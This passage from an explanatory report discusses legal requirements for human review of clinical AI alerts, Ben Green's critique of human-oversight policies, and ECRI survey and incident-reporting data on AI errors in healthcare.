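| GDPR Article 22 and the UK version | Not if the nurse and physician really decide | A person with real influence on the decision | No specific list |
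| US device law | Yes | FDA's guidance names nobody | The information in the device's required labelling |
| Section 1557 | Yes, if the hospital receives federal money | The hospital must look for discrimination, but nobody has to review each alert | No specific list |

The American answer on device status is the clearest, because FDA's guidance lists a sepsis alert as an example of a device, and a physician's involvement does not change that. The European answer depends partly on how the company describes its product. The company could claim that the software only puts waiting patients in order, without assessing or diagnosing them, though that would be difficult to claim for a product called a sepsis alert. Under that description, the alert would fall under emergency triage and the rules would apply from December 2027.

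The nurse would benefit most from knowing how often alerts are correct at her hospital. Neither Article 14 nor the FDA's list for exempt software specifically requires that figure. Finding patients the alert misses is part of monitoring the tool, not reviewing its alerts.

### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on human oversight. He argues that people cannot do what these policies expect of them. The policies therefore create a false sense of security, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility for the harm. If a nurse follows a wrong sepsis alert, for example, the vendor can say that she was free to reject it.

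Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, calls this a promising approach.

Defenders of human review can reply that it makes somebody responsible. A patient who thinks a decision was wrong can ask a named person to explain or change it, which is difficult when a computer decides alone. A reviewer can also catch rare errors that no developer anticipated, such as a false reading from a slipped oxygen sensor. Most of the intensive-care physicians in the London simulation stopped the extreme doses they were shown, and a hospital would not want to lose that protection just because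 reviewers do worse with subtle errors.

This reply is convincing for errors that a reviewer can see in a single patient, but much weaker for a bias like the care-management score's, which appears only across thousands of patients. Naming a responsible person also does little good if that person lacks the time or information to judge the advice. The nurse may then take the blame for a fault that only the vendor or the hospital could have found.

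Green's remedy has weaknesses too. A public vote on every alert in every hospital would be impractical, and approval before use would not detect a change in patients a year later. His demand for evidence that human review works is easier to adopt. Before relying on its nurses as a safeguard, a hospital could test whether they catch simulated errors. The AI Act already combines human oversight with duties on data and monitoring, but Article 14 does not explicitly require the kind of evidence Green wants.

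### What incident reports contain

Good records of AI errors would help settle this dispute, but few exist. ECRI (2026), an American patient-safety non-profit, says no central system tracks how often AI tools in healthcare give wrong or misleading output, or how often that output reaches a patient.

ECRI surveyed 124 people, most of them responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the previous year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not and 35% were unsure. About 11 people (9%) reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. The tools they encountered most were AI scribes, which write notes from conversations (37%), followed by decision support in the health record and clinical chatbots (31% each).

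These percentages are shares of respondents, not error rates, so someone who saw one mistake in 10,000 uses counts the same as someone who saw one every day. ECRI did not say in its announcement how it chose the respondents, and the survey covers many kinds of tool besides triage scores and alerts. The 35% who were unsure may be the most worrying group, because many of them are responsible for finding such errors.

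In August 2026 ECRI expanded its Problem Reporting Network, a free, confidential service started in 1972, to cover AI specifically. It asked clinicians and hospitals to report suspected errors, even those caught before they reached a patient. ECRI investigates each report and can warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators about hazards. If several hospitals report the same fault in one product, investigators may recognise a pattern in what each hospital had taken for an isolated mistake.

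Reports of this kind cannot show how well human review works, because people report only the errors they notice. A nurse who accepts a dangerous suggestion may never learn that it was wrong. If a patient's sepsis triggers no alert, staff may see a late diagnosis and not think to report the software. To estimate how often reviewers miss errors, a hospital would need to check a random sample of cases, including some in which the tool raised no alert.
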